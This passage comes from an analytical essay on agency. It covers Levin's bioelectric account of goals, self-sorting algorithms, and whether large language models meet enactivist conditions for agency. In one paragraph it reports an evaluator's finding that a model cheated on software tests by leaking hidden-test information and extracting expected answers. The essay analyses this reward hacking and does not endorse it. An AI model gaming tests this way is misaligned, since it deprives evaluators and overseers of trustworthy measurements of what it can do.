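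Levin also proposes a reason why cells first joined together. A cell surrounded by its own descendants has a more predictable environment, and connected cells can share information about events further away. They have to share selectively, because cells that share everything become too alike to do different jobs. This account is a hypothesis about evolution. The experiments on living tissue test the role of electrical signals, so they don't show how multicellular life began.

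Levin interprets cancer as the same process in reverse. In the simplified example, a cell that closes its gap junctions detects one unit again and starts dividing, even though the tissue already has 1,000 cells. Levin says this cell is no more selfish than its neighbours, but its "self" has shrunk from an organ to a single cell. Its goal also has a shorter time horizon. Healthy cells maintain a human body for up to about a hundred years, while cancer cells may kill their host, and themselves, within a year.

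This account predicts that changing the electrical state of cells can start or prevent cancer without changing their genes. Levin cites experiments on both effects. When researchers reduced the voltage across the membranes of a particular group of cells (depolarisation) in genetically normal tadpoles, normal pigment cells became metastatic. When researchers increased the membrane voltage of cells (hyperpolarisation), human cancer genes that normally cause tumours did not do so.

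The experiments are good evidence that voltage affects whether cells cooperate. They do not show that a goal has shrunk, because the cells can also be described as having lost a signal that was holding back their growth. In the simplified example, both descriptions are correct. Levin's description suggests a treatment, reconnecting cancer cells to their neighbours instead of killing them. If that worked where other approaches failed, it would support describing cells in terms of goals.

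### Worms, frog cells and lists of numbers

Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a fragment. Barium, which blocks potassium channels, quickly destroys a planarian's head, but the worm then grows a new head that functions in barium. Pezzulo and Levin report that the adaptation involved only a handful of genes out of tens of thousands, and that planarians had not met this problem in their evolutionary history. They describe the worm as finding a solution among a huge number of possible patterns of gene activity. The result doesn't show how the worm found the solution, and a general response to stress might account for much of the adaptation.

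Levin's laboratory has also changed the worm's body plan. If researchers briefly block the gap junctions in a cut fragment, it may grow a head at each end. If they later cut the two-headed worm in plain water, the pieces can grow two heads again, although nobody has altered its genes. This looks like resetting a thermostat, in that the same repair machinery now builds towards a different target.

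Xenobots are small clusters of cells from frog embryos that assemble themselves into bodies no frog has and move about. Pezzulo and Levin describe similar "Anthrobots" made from adult human cells. Natural selection never favoured either kind of body, so their behaviour is a problem for theories that derive purposes from evolutionary history. It is less of a problem for the organisational account, because every cell in a xenobot still has a metabolism.

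Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for similar abilities in something with no metabolism at all. A sorting algorithm is a short program that puts numbers in order. Usually one controller compares and moves all the numbers, but in this study each number was a "cell" that moved itself. The researchers used arrays of 100 cells, repeated each experiment 100 times, and wrote three rules:

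- *Bubble:* a cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
- *Insertion:* a cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, but only once all the cells to its left are in order.
- *Selection:* a cell tries to take the leftmost place, and if a smaller cell is already there, it tries the next place to the right.

All three rules sorted the array. The researchers then "froze" some cells so that they could not start a move. In a harsher condition, other cells could not move the frozen cells either. The self-moving versions left fewer numbers out of order than the ordinary algorithms did. With three immovable cells, the selection rule left an average of 2.91 errors and the bubble rule 5.37.

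Some arrays became less ordered before becoming more ordered, as when a cell that could not enter a frozen cell's place took the one beyond it. Zhang and colleagues call this "delayed gratification" and measure it as the gain in order minus the preceding loss, divided by that loss. If the share of cells in order falls by 4 percentage points and then rises by 5, the index is (5 − 4) / 4 = 0.25. Under the bubble rule, the average index was 0.24 with no frozen cells and 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. It rose less under the insertion rule, from 1.10 to 1.19, and showed no clear trend under the selection rule.

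Zhang and colleagues conclude that bubble and insertion cells backtrack more when there are obstacles. The index does not quite show this, because it compares the gain with the setback, so it would also rise if the setbacks became smaller.

Another experiment mixed cells with different rules in one array, although no cell could detect which rule another was following. The researchers measured how often neighbouring cells followed the same rule, which was about half the time at the start. As a control, they ran arrays in which the two labels stood for identical rules. The highest values during sorting were:

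| Mix | Identical rules | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Cells with the same rule clustered together more than chance would explain, until sorting the numbers separated them again. Zhang and colleagues write that the cells act as though they had a strong affinity for one another, but they also offer a simpler explanation, that cells that sort faster reach their places earlier and so tend to end up together. The selection rule takes about 1,100 swaps to sort an array, while the other two take about 2,450 and 2,480. When the researchers allowed repeated numbers, so that clusters could survive to the end, they lasted only in the mixes that included selection cells. This fits the speed explanation, which requires no preference for similar cells.

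The study is also weak evidence for goals by its own standard. Zhang and colleagues say that growing tissue is goal-directed because it detects and corrects errors in a closed loop. They describe their sorting rules as open-loop because no step checks whether a move had the desired effect. Each cell compares itself with other cells before it moves, but no step compares the whole array with a sorted one. By this standard, a thermostat is a better model of a regrowing limb than the sorting rules are, because it corrects errors in a closed loop.

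### Where Levin parts from the enactivists

In his 2019 article, Levin proposes to compare agents regardless of what they are made of or how they originated, and he includes software among the possible selves. His disagreement with the enactivists is easy to miss because his history of goals also begins with metabolism. He thinks the first goals were the set points of chemical circuits that kept early living things intact. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, even cite the article to support their claim that only living, self-producing systems can be conscious subjects.

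Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, argues that a real agent need not be made of any particular material or produced by evolution. He treats metabolism as one of many processes that can have set points, along with gene activity, bodily growth, and movement. He accepts that metabolism came first historically but rejects the constitutive claim that nothing without metabolism or something like it has purposes of its own.

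Levin wants to decide by experiment how much agency a system has, using what he calls *persuadability*. To change what a clock does, one has to alter its parts, but one can change a thermostat's set point without knowing how the heating works. An animal will learn from rewards even if the trainer knows nothing about its brain, and a person may change her mind when she hears a good argument. Levin's example is teaching a pigeon to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts. Present technology is far from being able to do this by controlling the right neurons one by one, but people have done it by training the bird. He infers that it is correct to model the pigeon as a learner, because this gives the most prediction and control for the least effort.

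Levin's account is a version of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde required an agent to be an individual independently of any observer, whereas Levin says that estimates of a system's intelligence depend on the observer and reveal as much about the observer as the system.

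Levin also replies to the view that living things really care while machines only behave as if they did. He asks which living things are supposed to care, and whether they include fish, single cells, or mitochondria, which produce energy inside cells and descend from free-living organisms. Engineers can also combine living tissue and machinery in any proportion, from a human brain with a few electrodes to a robot with some cultured brain cells. Levin sees no percentage of living tissue at which real caring would begin, and concludes that there is no line between real and apparent caring.

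Levin's argument shows that a line would be blurred, but not that there is no difference, just as noon differs from midnight although day turns gradually into night. The organisational account uses closure of constraints as its test, meaning that the constraints in a system maintain one another, and does not count living cells. In a robot with cultured neurons, the neurons would pass this test because they are living cells, but the whole robot would fail if nothing in it rebuilt the motors. The test is therefore an answer to Levin's demand for a convincing criterion, although it also gives unclear results in some cases.

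### What Levin and his colleagues say about AI

Pezzulo and Levin think that some AI systems and robots already show intelligence in James's sense. They don't extend this to every computation, since a simple loop through a list of numbers may have no flexibility at all, but they insist that only experiments can settle such cases. They propose to rate organisms and machines on three scales: *flexibility* (solving a problem in varied ways), *scalability* (taking on new kinds of problems and goals) and *autonomy* (maintaining oneself and one's own goals).

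Organisms plausibly rate high on autonomy because they help to produce the conditions of their own existence. Existing AI systems can be very flexible, but only within tasks that people set up. People usually also supply the training data, available actions and rewards, and interpret the results. Pezzulo and Levin would rate a system low on both scalability and autonomy if a designer had to keep supplying its objectives. They think this is changing as developers increasingly use methods such as self-play, in which a system learns by competing against itself.

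Their advice to engineers sounds enactivist. They recommend building in autonomy from the beginning, and their long-term milestones include machines that maintain and produce themselves. But they recommend this because they expect it to make AI more adaptable, not because they think a machine could have no goals without it. They write that the capacity to sustain one's own existence is a precondition for everything else in organisms, "but not necessarily in artificial systems". They also disclose that Levin's laboratory receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that works on bio-inspired AI.

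Cancer is possible because the cells of a body can pursue goals of their own, and machines built from parts with their own goals would carry a similar risk. Pezzulo and Levin say that "robot cancer" is not a problem now, because the parts of our machines have very little autonomy, but that it could become one.

Other researchers have adopted Levin's approach without his larger claims. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) use his continuum to justify psychological measurements of AI systems, such as tests of how easily a user can mislead them, while leaving open whether the systems have minds.

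### Whether a useful description makes a goal real

The most obvious objection is that a description can be useful without being true of what it describes. Physicists can predict the path of a light ray by assuming that it takes the quickest route between two points, without believing that light has a goal. Kant had a similar worry about organisms, which he expressed with the phrase "as if". If an observer's success justifies talk of goals, the goals may belong to the observer's method instead of the system.

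One of Levin's replies is that a description in terms of goals has to outperform simpler ones. A thermos keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but there is no reason to say it knows which to do, since thermodynamics predicts its behaviour just as well. Newton's laws alone will not predict where a living mouse at the top of a hill will go, so a model of the mouse has to include its goals. The light ray would presumably fail this test, like the thermos.

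Levin also argues that attributing too much agency to a system wastes effort, but attributing too little can make us miss medical treatments and mistreat beings that deserve consideration. He gives the example of gene regulatory networks, sets of genes that switch one another on and off. Biologists usually assume that they can change such a network only by altering its genes or connections. But when researchers tested models of these networks for learning, they found several kinds, including learning to associate one stimulus with another. This finding might lead to better ways of timing drug doses.

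These replies show that attributing goals can be a disciplined scientific method. The worm experiments provide stronger support, because researchers appear to have changed a target stored in the animal's tissue and then watched the animal build towards it. This is evidence that the worm itself has a set point, whether or not an observer finds it useful to describe one.

But a thermostat also has a set point inside it that people can change, and a heating network that keeps ten thousand flats at 20 degrees regulates a much larger region than a bacterium does. Levin's test can show that a system has a goal and how large the goal is, but not whether it is intrinsic or derivative. In 2022 he denied that a system's origin is a reliable guide to its agency. In the 2026 paper, Pezzulo and Levin give the distinction more weight and call for methods to establish whether systems generate their own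 goals or inherit them from others.

They also look for a more objective way to say where an agent ends, using the *Markov blanket*, a set of states that statistically separates a system from its surroundings. Once the state of the blanket is known, information about the outside does not help predict the inside. They acknowledge that critics urge caution about applying the idea to organisms and dispute whether it extends from cells to whole animals and societies. Even where it does apply, it marks a boundary without showing that the system inside has purposes of its own.

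The other main objection is that Levin finds agents in too many places. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, cite his suggestion that memories can be agents. A traumatic memory, for example, can persist and spread in the brain although the person tries to suppress it. They consider this broad notion illuminating in biology but "far removed" from the kind of agency involved in deliberation. In their view, that kind requires a system to build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably choose the best. They do not claim that theirs is the only legitimate concept of agency, so they are disagreeing with Levin about which concept to use more than refuting him.

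They describe the memory example as treating agency as self-maintenance. That makes it a problem for some enactivists as well. Those who think a network of habits can sustain itself and set its own norms have to explain why a persistent memory cannot. Levin can at least apply his usual test. If treating a traumatic memory as an agent helped therapists predict when it would return or find better ways to weaken it, he would have a reason to keep the description. If ordinary theories of fear and avoidance did just as well, he would have no more reason to call the memory an agent than the thermos.

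## Whether large language models meet the conditions for agency

Programmers who use a large language model to repair software often predict what it will do next by assuming that it is trying to make the tests pass. If no simpler description predicts its behaviour as well, Levin's test gives them a reason to call it an agent. The 2009 definition of agency is stricter. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply that definition to language models and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents.

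A large language model is a program that continues text. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts them into numbers. It then calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the end of the text, and starts again with the longer text. GPT-3, the 2020 model that Barandiaran and Almendros take as their example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 175 billion *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine the results of these calculations.

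Developers set the weights by training. They give the model the beginning of a passage, such as "Elephants don't play", and compare its probabilities with the word that comes next, here "chess". A *loss function* turns the error into a number, commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. If it gave "chess" 1 per cent, the loss is about 4.6, and if it gave "chess" 50 per cent, the loss is about 0.7. An algorithm then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In later stages, developers reward answers that people or other models rate highly. After training, the weights normally stay the same however much people use the model.

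### The conditions applied

*Individuality* requires a system to produce itself, or at least sustain itself. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a large language model fails this condition because people build it, keep it running and determine the environment it operates in. They add that the model's own activity neither produces it nor even directly affects it. Answering a million questions leaves a model's weights unchanged, whereas practising a piece changes a violinist's nervous system.

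A language model's output can help to shape its weights. In a training method called Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the rewritten versions. But the developers decide when this happens, and a model that nobody retrains stays intact, although its information goes out of date, as a printed encyclopedia's does.

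*Normativity* requires norms that come from the system's own need to keep itself going. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model is not precarious and does not set its own goals, because its standards come from a loss function external to its operations. That external origin is not decisive on its own, since natural selection also shaped bacteria from outside. But a bacterium can fall apart if things go badly, whereas bad answers do not affect a model's weights once training is over. The lack of precariousness is therefore the stronger half of the argument, and the loss function mainly explains how the model came to behave as it does.

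Barandiaran and Almendros regard the purposes in a language model's output as derivative. They call a model "purpose-structured" because it learned from texts that people wrote for purposes, such as recipes and letters of complaint, and produces text with the same organisation. They also call it "purpose-bound" because further training keeps its output within limits that people find sensible. A model's recipe lists the ingredients before the steps because human recipes do, and it contains no bleach partly because human raters would object. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the organisation learned from human texts also shapes what it writes next.

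Barandiaran and Almendros find that a model partly meets the condition of *interactional asymmetry*, which requires the system to be a source of the interaction. A bare model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and it keeps no memory apart from the text. For example, a model asked to think of a number and keep it secret has no number unless it writes one down. Reasoning models, which produce a working text before they answer, can write the number where the user does not see it, but this is still a note and not a change in the model. Barandiaran and Almendros compare GPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

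Each token that a model produces becomes part of the input for the next, and agent software extends this loop by adding longer memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and cooperation among several models. A model can then write a plan into a file, run a program, and revise the plan if the program fails. In the terms of the 2009 equations, some of the conditions of the interaction now depend on the system's own state. A thermostat's switch achieves that too, so this is the easiest of the three conditions for a machine to meet. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such systems are no longer purely reactive, but deny that they are agents because they fail the other two conditions.

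The verdict that language models are not agents rests on their lack of self-individuation at any level, not just the metabolic one. Barandiaran and Almendros say that self-individuation need not be metabolic, and they give a person's self-sustaining network of habits as an example. By that standard, the simulated robots with habits come closer to agency than a language model does, because a robot's habit fades if the robot stops enacting it, whereas a model does not lose its ability to write sonnets through lack of practice. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of a genuine digital agent with a different organisation.

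Researchers who read the conditions loosely get a different result. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which proposes a way to classify AI agents, describes individuality as being a distinct entity, asymmetry as being able to initiate actions independently, and normativity as having specific goals guide one's behaviour. Most agent software would meet these conditions. But a toaster is also a distinct entity, and goals can guide a system's behaviour even if someone else chose them, so this version omits the requirements meant to separate agents from tools.

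### Claims about performance that have aged

Barandiaran and Almendros also cite behavioural evidence for their verdict on normativity. They write that ChatGPT often fails to recognise its own failures and repeats unproductive answers, although it can usually find the errors when asked. This no longer describes the strongest systems well. The paper acknowledges that developers now build planning and self-evaluation into reasoning models, and the working text of these models often includes checks and corrections that nobody requested.

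They also claim that models score far below humans on tests of agents. To explain why, they give the example of a system that carries out 98 per cent of a cake recipe correctly but still leaves eggshells in the mixture and puts it in the fridge. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time and nothing corrects the failures, a job of 35 steps succeeds about half the time and a job of 100 steps about 13 per cent of the time. Success at long tasks is therefore evidence that a system can catch its own mistakes.

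METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements in this range unreliable because only 5 of the 228 tasks in the test were that long.

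METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is third-hand, but even the earlier figures show that "far behind humans" is wrong for well-defined software tasks.

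Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an earlier METR experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 per run. The two that made real progress gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR's very rough estimate is that people spend $2,500 on each one-per-cent gain.

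The way these models are trained explains this weakness more simply than a lack of norms does, although a system without a standard of its own should also struggle most where nobody has defined success. Training by reward works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, so progress should be slower elsewhere. The gap may also close, as earlier gaps did. Agency also doesn't depend on doing well at such tasks. A bacterium would fail every one of METR's tasks and still meet the 2009 conditions, and a person who is bad at judging philosophical arguments still acts by her own norms. Barandiaran and Almendros's case doesn't need the claims about performance and is better without them.

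Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standard it uses is its own. A thermostat can evaluate its behaviour, but not by its own standard. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards and can judge a whole course of behaviour by its later consequences, but a designer still defines the reward. Rafiee and Sutton think that language models can't evaluate their own behaviour and have no standard of their own, because they learn by imitating human text and need external signals to evaluate their output. The claim about self-evaluation is doubtful for reasoning models, which developers also train with rewards, but the claim that the standard is not the model's own still holds.

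A system can defy its users' wishes without having norms that come from its own organisation. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. This was plainly not what the testers wanted, but training that rewards passing tests could produce the same behaviour. In that case, the model was meeting one external standard, the score, at the expense of another, the rules. METR also thinks that the prompts in the test set-up can affect how often models cheat.

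### Operations, actions and a library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish operations from actions, which gives a name to the skilled work a language model might do without being an agent. An *operation* is a sequence of events that someone can interpret as leading to some end state, so its definition comes from outside the system that carries it out. An *action* is defined from within, by the agent that performs it. They use *task* for anything that can be either. Translating a contract is a task, and on their view it is an action when a translator does it and an operation when a model does it, even if the two translations are identical.

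Barandiaran and Almendros classify a language model as an *automaton*, a system that carries out operations without human intervention but does not define its own identity or norms. They call it an "interlocutor automaton" and describe it as a library that talks. They use "interlocutor" in two senses, because the model can hold a conversation and also serves as an intermediary between people and the enormous body of human writing it was trained on.

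The human partner contributes a good deal to a conversation with a language model. People who ask a question anticipate an answer, and they can imagine the replies of someone absent, as when they rehearse an argument with a friend in their heads. A language model's replies, however, come from outside the user. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that the user has a genuine experience of conversation although there is no agent on the other side. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), an enactive study of such conversations, agrees and holds that a model can maintain the linguistic setting in which people understand one another without being an autonomous participant.

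This description suits a chatbot better than a program that works alone for hours on a software project. Barandiaran and Almendros also call models "performers" and "operators" when they work in suitable digital environments, and those terms fit the newer systems better. Their claim that the system performs operations rather than actions depends on there being no self-sustaining individual to own the actions, so it is important to look for one in the right place.

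### Which thing would be the agent

Barandiaran and Almendros remark that it is hard to tell what "the system" in GPT is. It could be the text being processed, the calculations, or the hardware, which is indifferent to what it computes or whether it computes at all. A critic could therefore suspect that they examined the wrong candidate. The table extends their reasoning to four candidates.

| Candidate | Does it produce or sustain itself? | Does it have a norm of its own? | Is it a source of its interactions? |
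|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No, they last as any stored file does | No | No, they do nothing until a computer runs them |
| One running session | No, other software and hardware keep it going | No, ending may be a success | Partly, since its output becomes its input |
| A long-running agent with memory and tools | At most it maintains its notes | Not normally, since users set its goals | Largely, within limits that people set |
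| A data centre with its staff | Partly, through the work of the staff | Possibly, as an organisation of people | Yes, as an organisation of people |

The weights are the easiest to rule out as agents. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) points out that an algorithm spends no energy on persisting, and that people can store, erase and reload it indefinitely without affecting its performance. Storage alone doesn't disqualify something, since laboratories also keep bacteria in freezers for years. But a thawed bacterium has to resume its metabolism or it will disintegrate, while weights on a running computer need nothing more than they did on disk.

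A session with a language model is precarious in one respect, since it stops if the power fails, and each token depends on the tokens before it. But the tokens do not produce or repair the calculations that generate them, so a session resembles Nave's game of swingball, in which only the activity is at risk. Most sessions are also supposed to end. A session that answers the question and stops has gone well, so its success cannot depend on whether it continues. Salmon also die after spawning, but spawning continues an organisation that their offspring share. A finished session does not change the weights or help produce the next session.

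The long-running agent is the most promising of the purely technical candidates. Its notes guide its behaviour, and its behaviour rewrites the notes. In ordinary software, files last until somebody deletes them. But suppose the agent's software deleted any note the agent had not used for a month. A way of working would then survive only if the agent kept using it, much as a simulated robot's habit does. This would give the agent a threshold to meet, though only in the thin sense that applied to the protocell. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) classifies persistent personal agents as taking part in language without having a body or being precarious. It counts an artificial system as precarious only if the system regulates conditions of its own continued organisation or capacity, and those conditions can fail partly because of what the system does.

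### Whether a data centre has a metabolism

Bekkers and Ciaunica consider the objection that a large language model has a metabolism because the data centre it runs in takes in energy, gives off heat and replaces its broken parts. They reply that the hardware has no intrinsic interest in the algorithm's survival. This reply is weak, because an enzyme has no interest in the cell's survival either. A cell's norms are supposed to come from how its parts depend on one another, not from the parts' interests.

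They give a better reply elsewhere in the same paper, where they say that self-production means making one's components from raw matter. A system that maintains itself with prefabricated parts and a control system designed by someone else does not qualify. This explains why using energy, as a refrigerator does, is not enough. A cell uses some of its energy to rebuild itself, whereas the electricity in a data centre powers calculations and cooling but does not make chips.

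The objection gets stronger if the people who run the data centre count as part of it. Customers pay to use the model, and the money pays for the electricity, staff and new servers that keep the service running. Each part then depends on others and helps to maintain others. The servers arrive ready-made, but people also have to get nine of the amino acids in their proteins from food. A body has to do far more work to use an amino acid than a data centre does to use a server, but this is a difference of degree.

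If the data centre and its staff together pass the test, the agent is a business made up largely of people, and the model would be one of its parts. On the organisational account, the model might have a function, since the model and the business help to maintain each other, but a heart has a function without being an agent. The business could also switch to a different model and keep operating.

This answer depends on the role of human workers. Barandiaran and Almendros stress how much human work the models need, from the writing used as training data to the poorly paid labour of rating answers and filtering out harmful material. That dependence reflects how the industry works now, and it could weaken. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study claiming that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Helping to develop later models is still far from running power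 stations and chip factories. But if machines took over all of that work, pointing to the staff would no longer answer the objection.

### Jaeger's argument that algorithms only mimic agency

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that present language models are not agents, but leave open whether future systems could be. Jaeger argues that no purely algorithmic system can be an agent, even one that controls a robot. He proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry", and predicts that artificial general intelligence, if it ever appears, will come from a biological laboratory. He bases his argument on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

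Jaeger's argument from *self-manufacture* follows the organisational account in tracing an organism's goals to constraints that produce one another. An algorithm's goals, he argues, come from whoever supplies its instructions, data and computing environment. He adds that a larger model would be no closer to agency, because it would still lack the necessary kind of organisation. He grants that programs can simulate self-production, as researchers have shown with grids of cells that change according to simple rules, but he doubts that any simulation could capture everything an organism can do.

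Bekkers and Ciaunica make a similar point when they say that a perfect simulation of a kidney does not filter blood. But a perfect simulation of a pocket calculator does add numbers, so whether their point applies to agency depends on which of these agency resembles. The kidney is the right comparison for metabolism, since a simulated metabolism makes no molecules. It is much less clear that it is the right comparison for a self-sustaining network of habits, because the regulation itself might be the same in a simulation as in a nervous system.

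The argument from *embodiment* starts with the separation of software and hardware, which lets one computer run any program. In a cell, by contrast, the genes specify the enzymes that read and copy them, and those enzymes work only after folding into shapes that depend on conditions throughout the cell. An algorithm can affect the world only through its users or through equipment that others attached. Jaeger is right about this difference, and it explains why the same weights can run on many machines. But a person who speaks through a voice synthesiser also uses equipment that others built, so external equipment does not rule out agency. The fact that the algorithm makes nothing it depends on does count against it, but the condition of individuality already covers that.

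Jaeger's remaining argument uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between *small* and *large worlds*. In a small world, every problem has a defined starting point, a defined goal and a limited set of possible steps between them. Organisms live in a large world and have to work out what is relevant before they can solve anything. Jaeger thinks an algorithm never faces this difficulty, because its world consists entirely of its code, its data and its computing environment.

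Jaeger's argument about relevance has held up worst. Jaeger credits bacteria with solving the problem of relevance, since they have evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison. But the bacteria in Adler's experiments swam towards certain molecules whether or not they could use them, so they seem to rely on a fixed set of categories. If evolved mechanisms can count as a grasp of relevance, it is unclear why mechanisms acquired through training cannot. GPT-5.6 Sol also found ways to raise its test score that the designers had ruled out or not foreseen. Jaeger could reply that a model's vocabulary defines in advance the set of texts it can produce. But every book that anyone could write in English also belongs to a set defined in advance, and we can't infer from this how narrow the author's world is.

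His conclusions about general intelligence partly follow from his definition, which includes setting one's own goals. He also infers that discussion should focus on the dangers of narrow tools instead of the prospect of artificial agents. This does not follow from the lack of intrinsic purposes, because a system that performs long tasks competently can do damage whether or not its goals are its own. Bekkers and Ciaunica also deny that AI systems have any inner life, but they say their view makes the problem of controlling a powerful system more serious.

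### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define mental states by what they do in a system, not by what the system is made of. In the version that Barandiaran and Almendros discuss, having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world. For example, someone who reads that it will rain and knows that umbrellas keep rain off infers that they should take one. A language model can make the same inference, and if its weights compress enough of what people have written, they plausibly contain a model of the world described in that writing. The language model cannot see the rain, but neither can a person who reads the forecast indoors. It cannot pick up an umbrella, but it can tell someone else to, or signal a car to close its roof window. On this view, whether a system sustains itself has no bearing on whether it is an agent.

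Barandiaran and Almendros reply that this attributes agency too readily, because not every output of a system is an action. They contrast reaching for a bicycle with being pushed towards it by the wind. But functionalists can explain the difference, since a representation of the bicycle as something the person wants causes the reaching but not the push. By the same reasoning, a command that a model issues because its plan requires it would count as an action. To resist this conclusion, an enactivist has to show that a represented goal is the system's own only if the system has something at stake. The argument from precariousness supports that claim only if we assume that continuing to exist matters to the system, an assumption that was also unsupported in the case of the cell.

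For some purposes the functional view is more useful. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes assessing a system by how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. None of these requires the system to maintain itself. A regulator who wants to know what a program will do unsupervised does not need to settle whether it has a self.

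Functionalists also face difficulties, because they need evidence that a system draws inferences from representations, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on agentic systems as sparse overall. Success at tasks that take skilled people many hours suggests that something inside the system keeps track of the task, but it does not show what form this tracking takes.

Functionalists also have to say which thing is the agent. The weights store knowledge, but they do not represent the goal of repairing a particular program until someone starts a session and asks for it. The agent would have to be the session, or the long-running system that carries notes from one session to the next. If it is the session, a popular model is the shared mechanism of a vast number of agents rather than a single agent, and most of those agents exist for only a few minutes.

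## Artificial systems that act to keep themselves going

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents mainly because nothing a model does keeps it in existence. For more than twenty years, researchers have been trying to build artificial systems whose behaviour does affect whether they continue. Three questions help to compare these systems with a bacterium:

1. *Does its activity produce what it consists of?* A bacterium makes its own proteins and membrane.
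2. *Does failure destroy it, or only end an episode?* A starved bacterium falls apart, and nobody can start it again.
3. *Who set the variable it defends?* A bacterium needs a certain supply of energy because of how it is built, and nobody chose that threshold for it.

### Robots that rewire themselves

In 2000, Di Paolo simulated a robot with two light sensors, two wheels and a small network of artificial nerve cells. Following Ashby's idea of variables that must stay within limits, he gave each nerve cell a normal range of activity. A cell's connections changed only while its activity was outside that range. He used simulated evolution to select robots that both approached lamps and kept their cells in range.

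He then swapped the left and right sensors. At first the robots turned away from the lamps. The swap also disturbed the activity of their nerve cells, which set off the rewiring. After a long period, some robots were approaching lamps again, although evolution had never exposed them to swapped sensors. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010), which develops a related model, describes this as a minimal replication of a 1962 psychological experiment on how a person adapts. People who wear spectacles that reverse left and right also learn to move normally again.

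Di Paolo's robots recovered a skill without an outside signal that they had lost it. But they gained nothing from light. They had no battery to charge, and a robot could have driven away from lamps forever as long as its artificial neurons stayed stable. Approaching lamps went together with internal stability only because Di Paolo had selected for both. Hunger and food are connected more closely, since an animal that stops eating runs out of the material its nerve cells are made of.

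Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke wanted to remove this kind of dependence on the designer. They argued that robotics had paid attention to bodies but still let designers define and control what counted as success. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposed design principles, which De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau (2009), in *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence*, set out as follows:

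- An artificial agent must be able to generate its own systemic identity, meaning the organisation that a self-maintaining system keeps up (1a), or at least to change it (1b).
- It must be able to generate its own sensorimotor identity (2a), or at least to change it (2b).
- It must actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a condition for its own viability (3).

De Loor and colleagues explain 1b as a compromise, because 1a is so hard to achieve. They connect Di Paolo's robots with 2b and 3, so even these robots, built in the same spirit, do not generate an identity. Froese and Ziemke also described a "hard problem" for their programme, which is to specify the rules by which a system would modify itself to preserve itself. This seems to be more than an engineering problem, since whoever writes those rules has already decided what counts as preservation.

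Simulations of self-production come closest to 1a. Varela, Maturana and Uribe published the original one in 1974. It runs on a grid, where a membrane encloses a catalyst and lets raw material through but not the catalyst. The catalyst turns the raw material into new pieces of membrane, which can fill holes. If a hole stays open, the catalyst drifts out and production stops. Moreno and colleagues later made such a cell able to move when raw material flows across the grid. In other models, the modeller fixes the membrane's position in advance, so the cell does not itself produce the difference between inside and outside.

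De Loor and colleagues treat the enactive view as a metaphor for artificial intelligence, and they think it is probably absurd to ascribe first-hand experience to a machine. They also object that the 2009 principles leave out changes in the environment. For example, people who cross a field wear a path, and the path then changes where people walk. They think an artificial agent would need a world that its own actions irreversibly alter, and they propose putting people into that world.

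### Reward as a return to a set point

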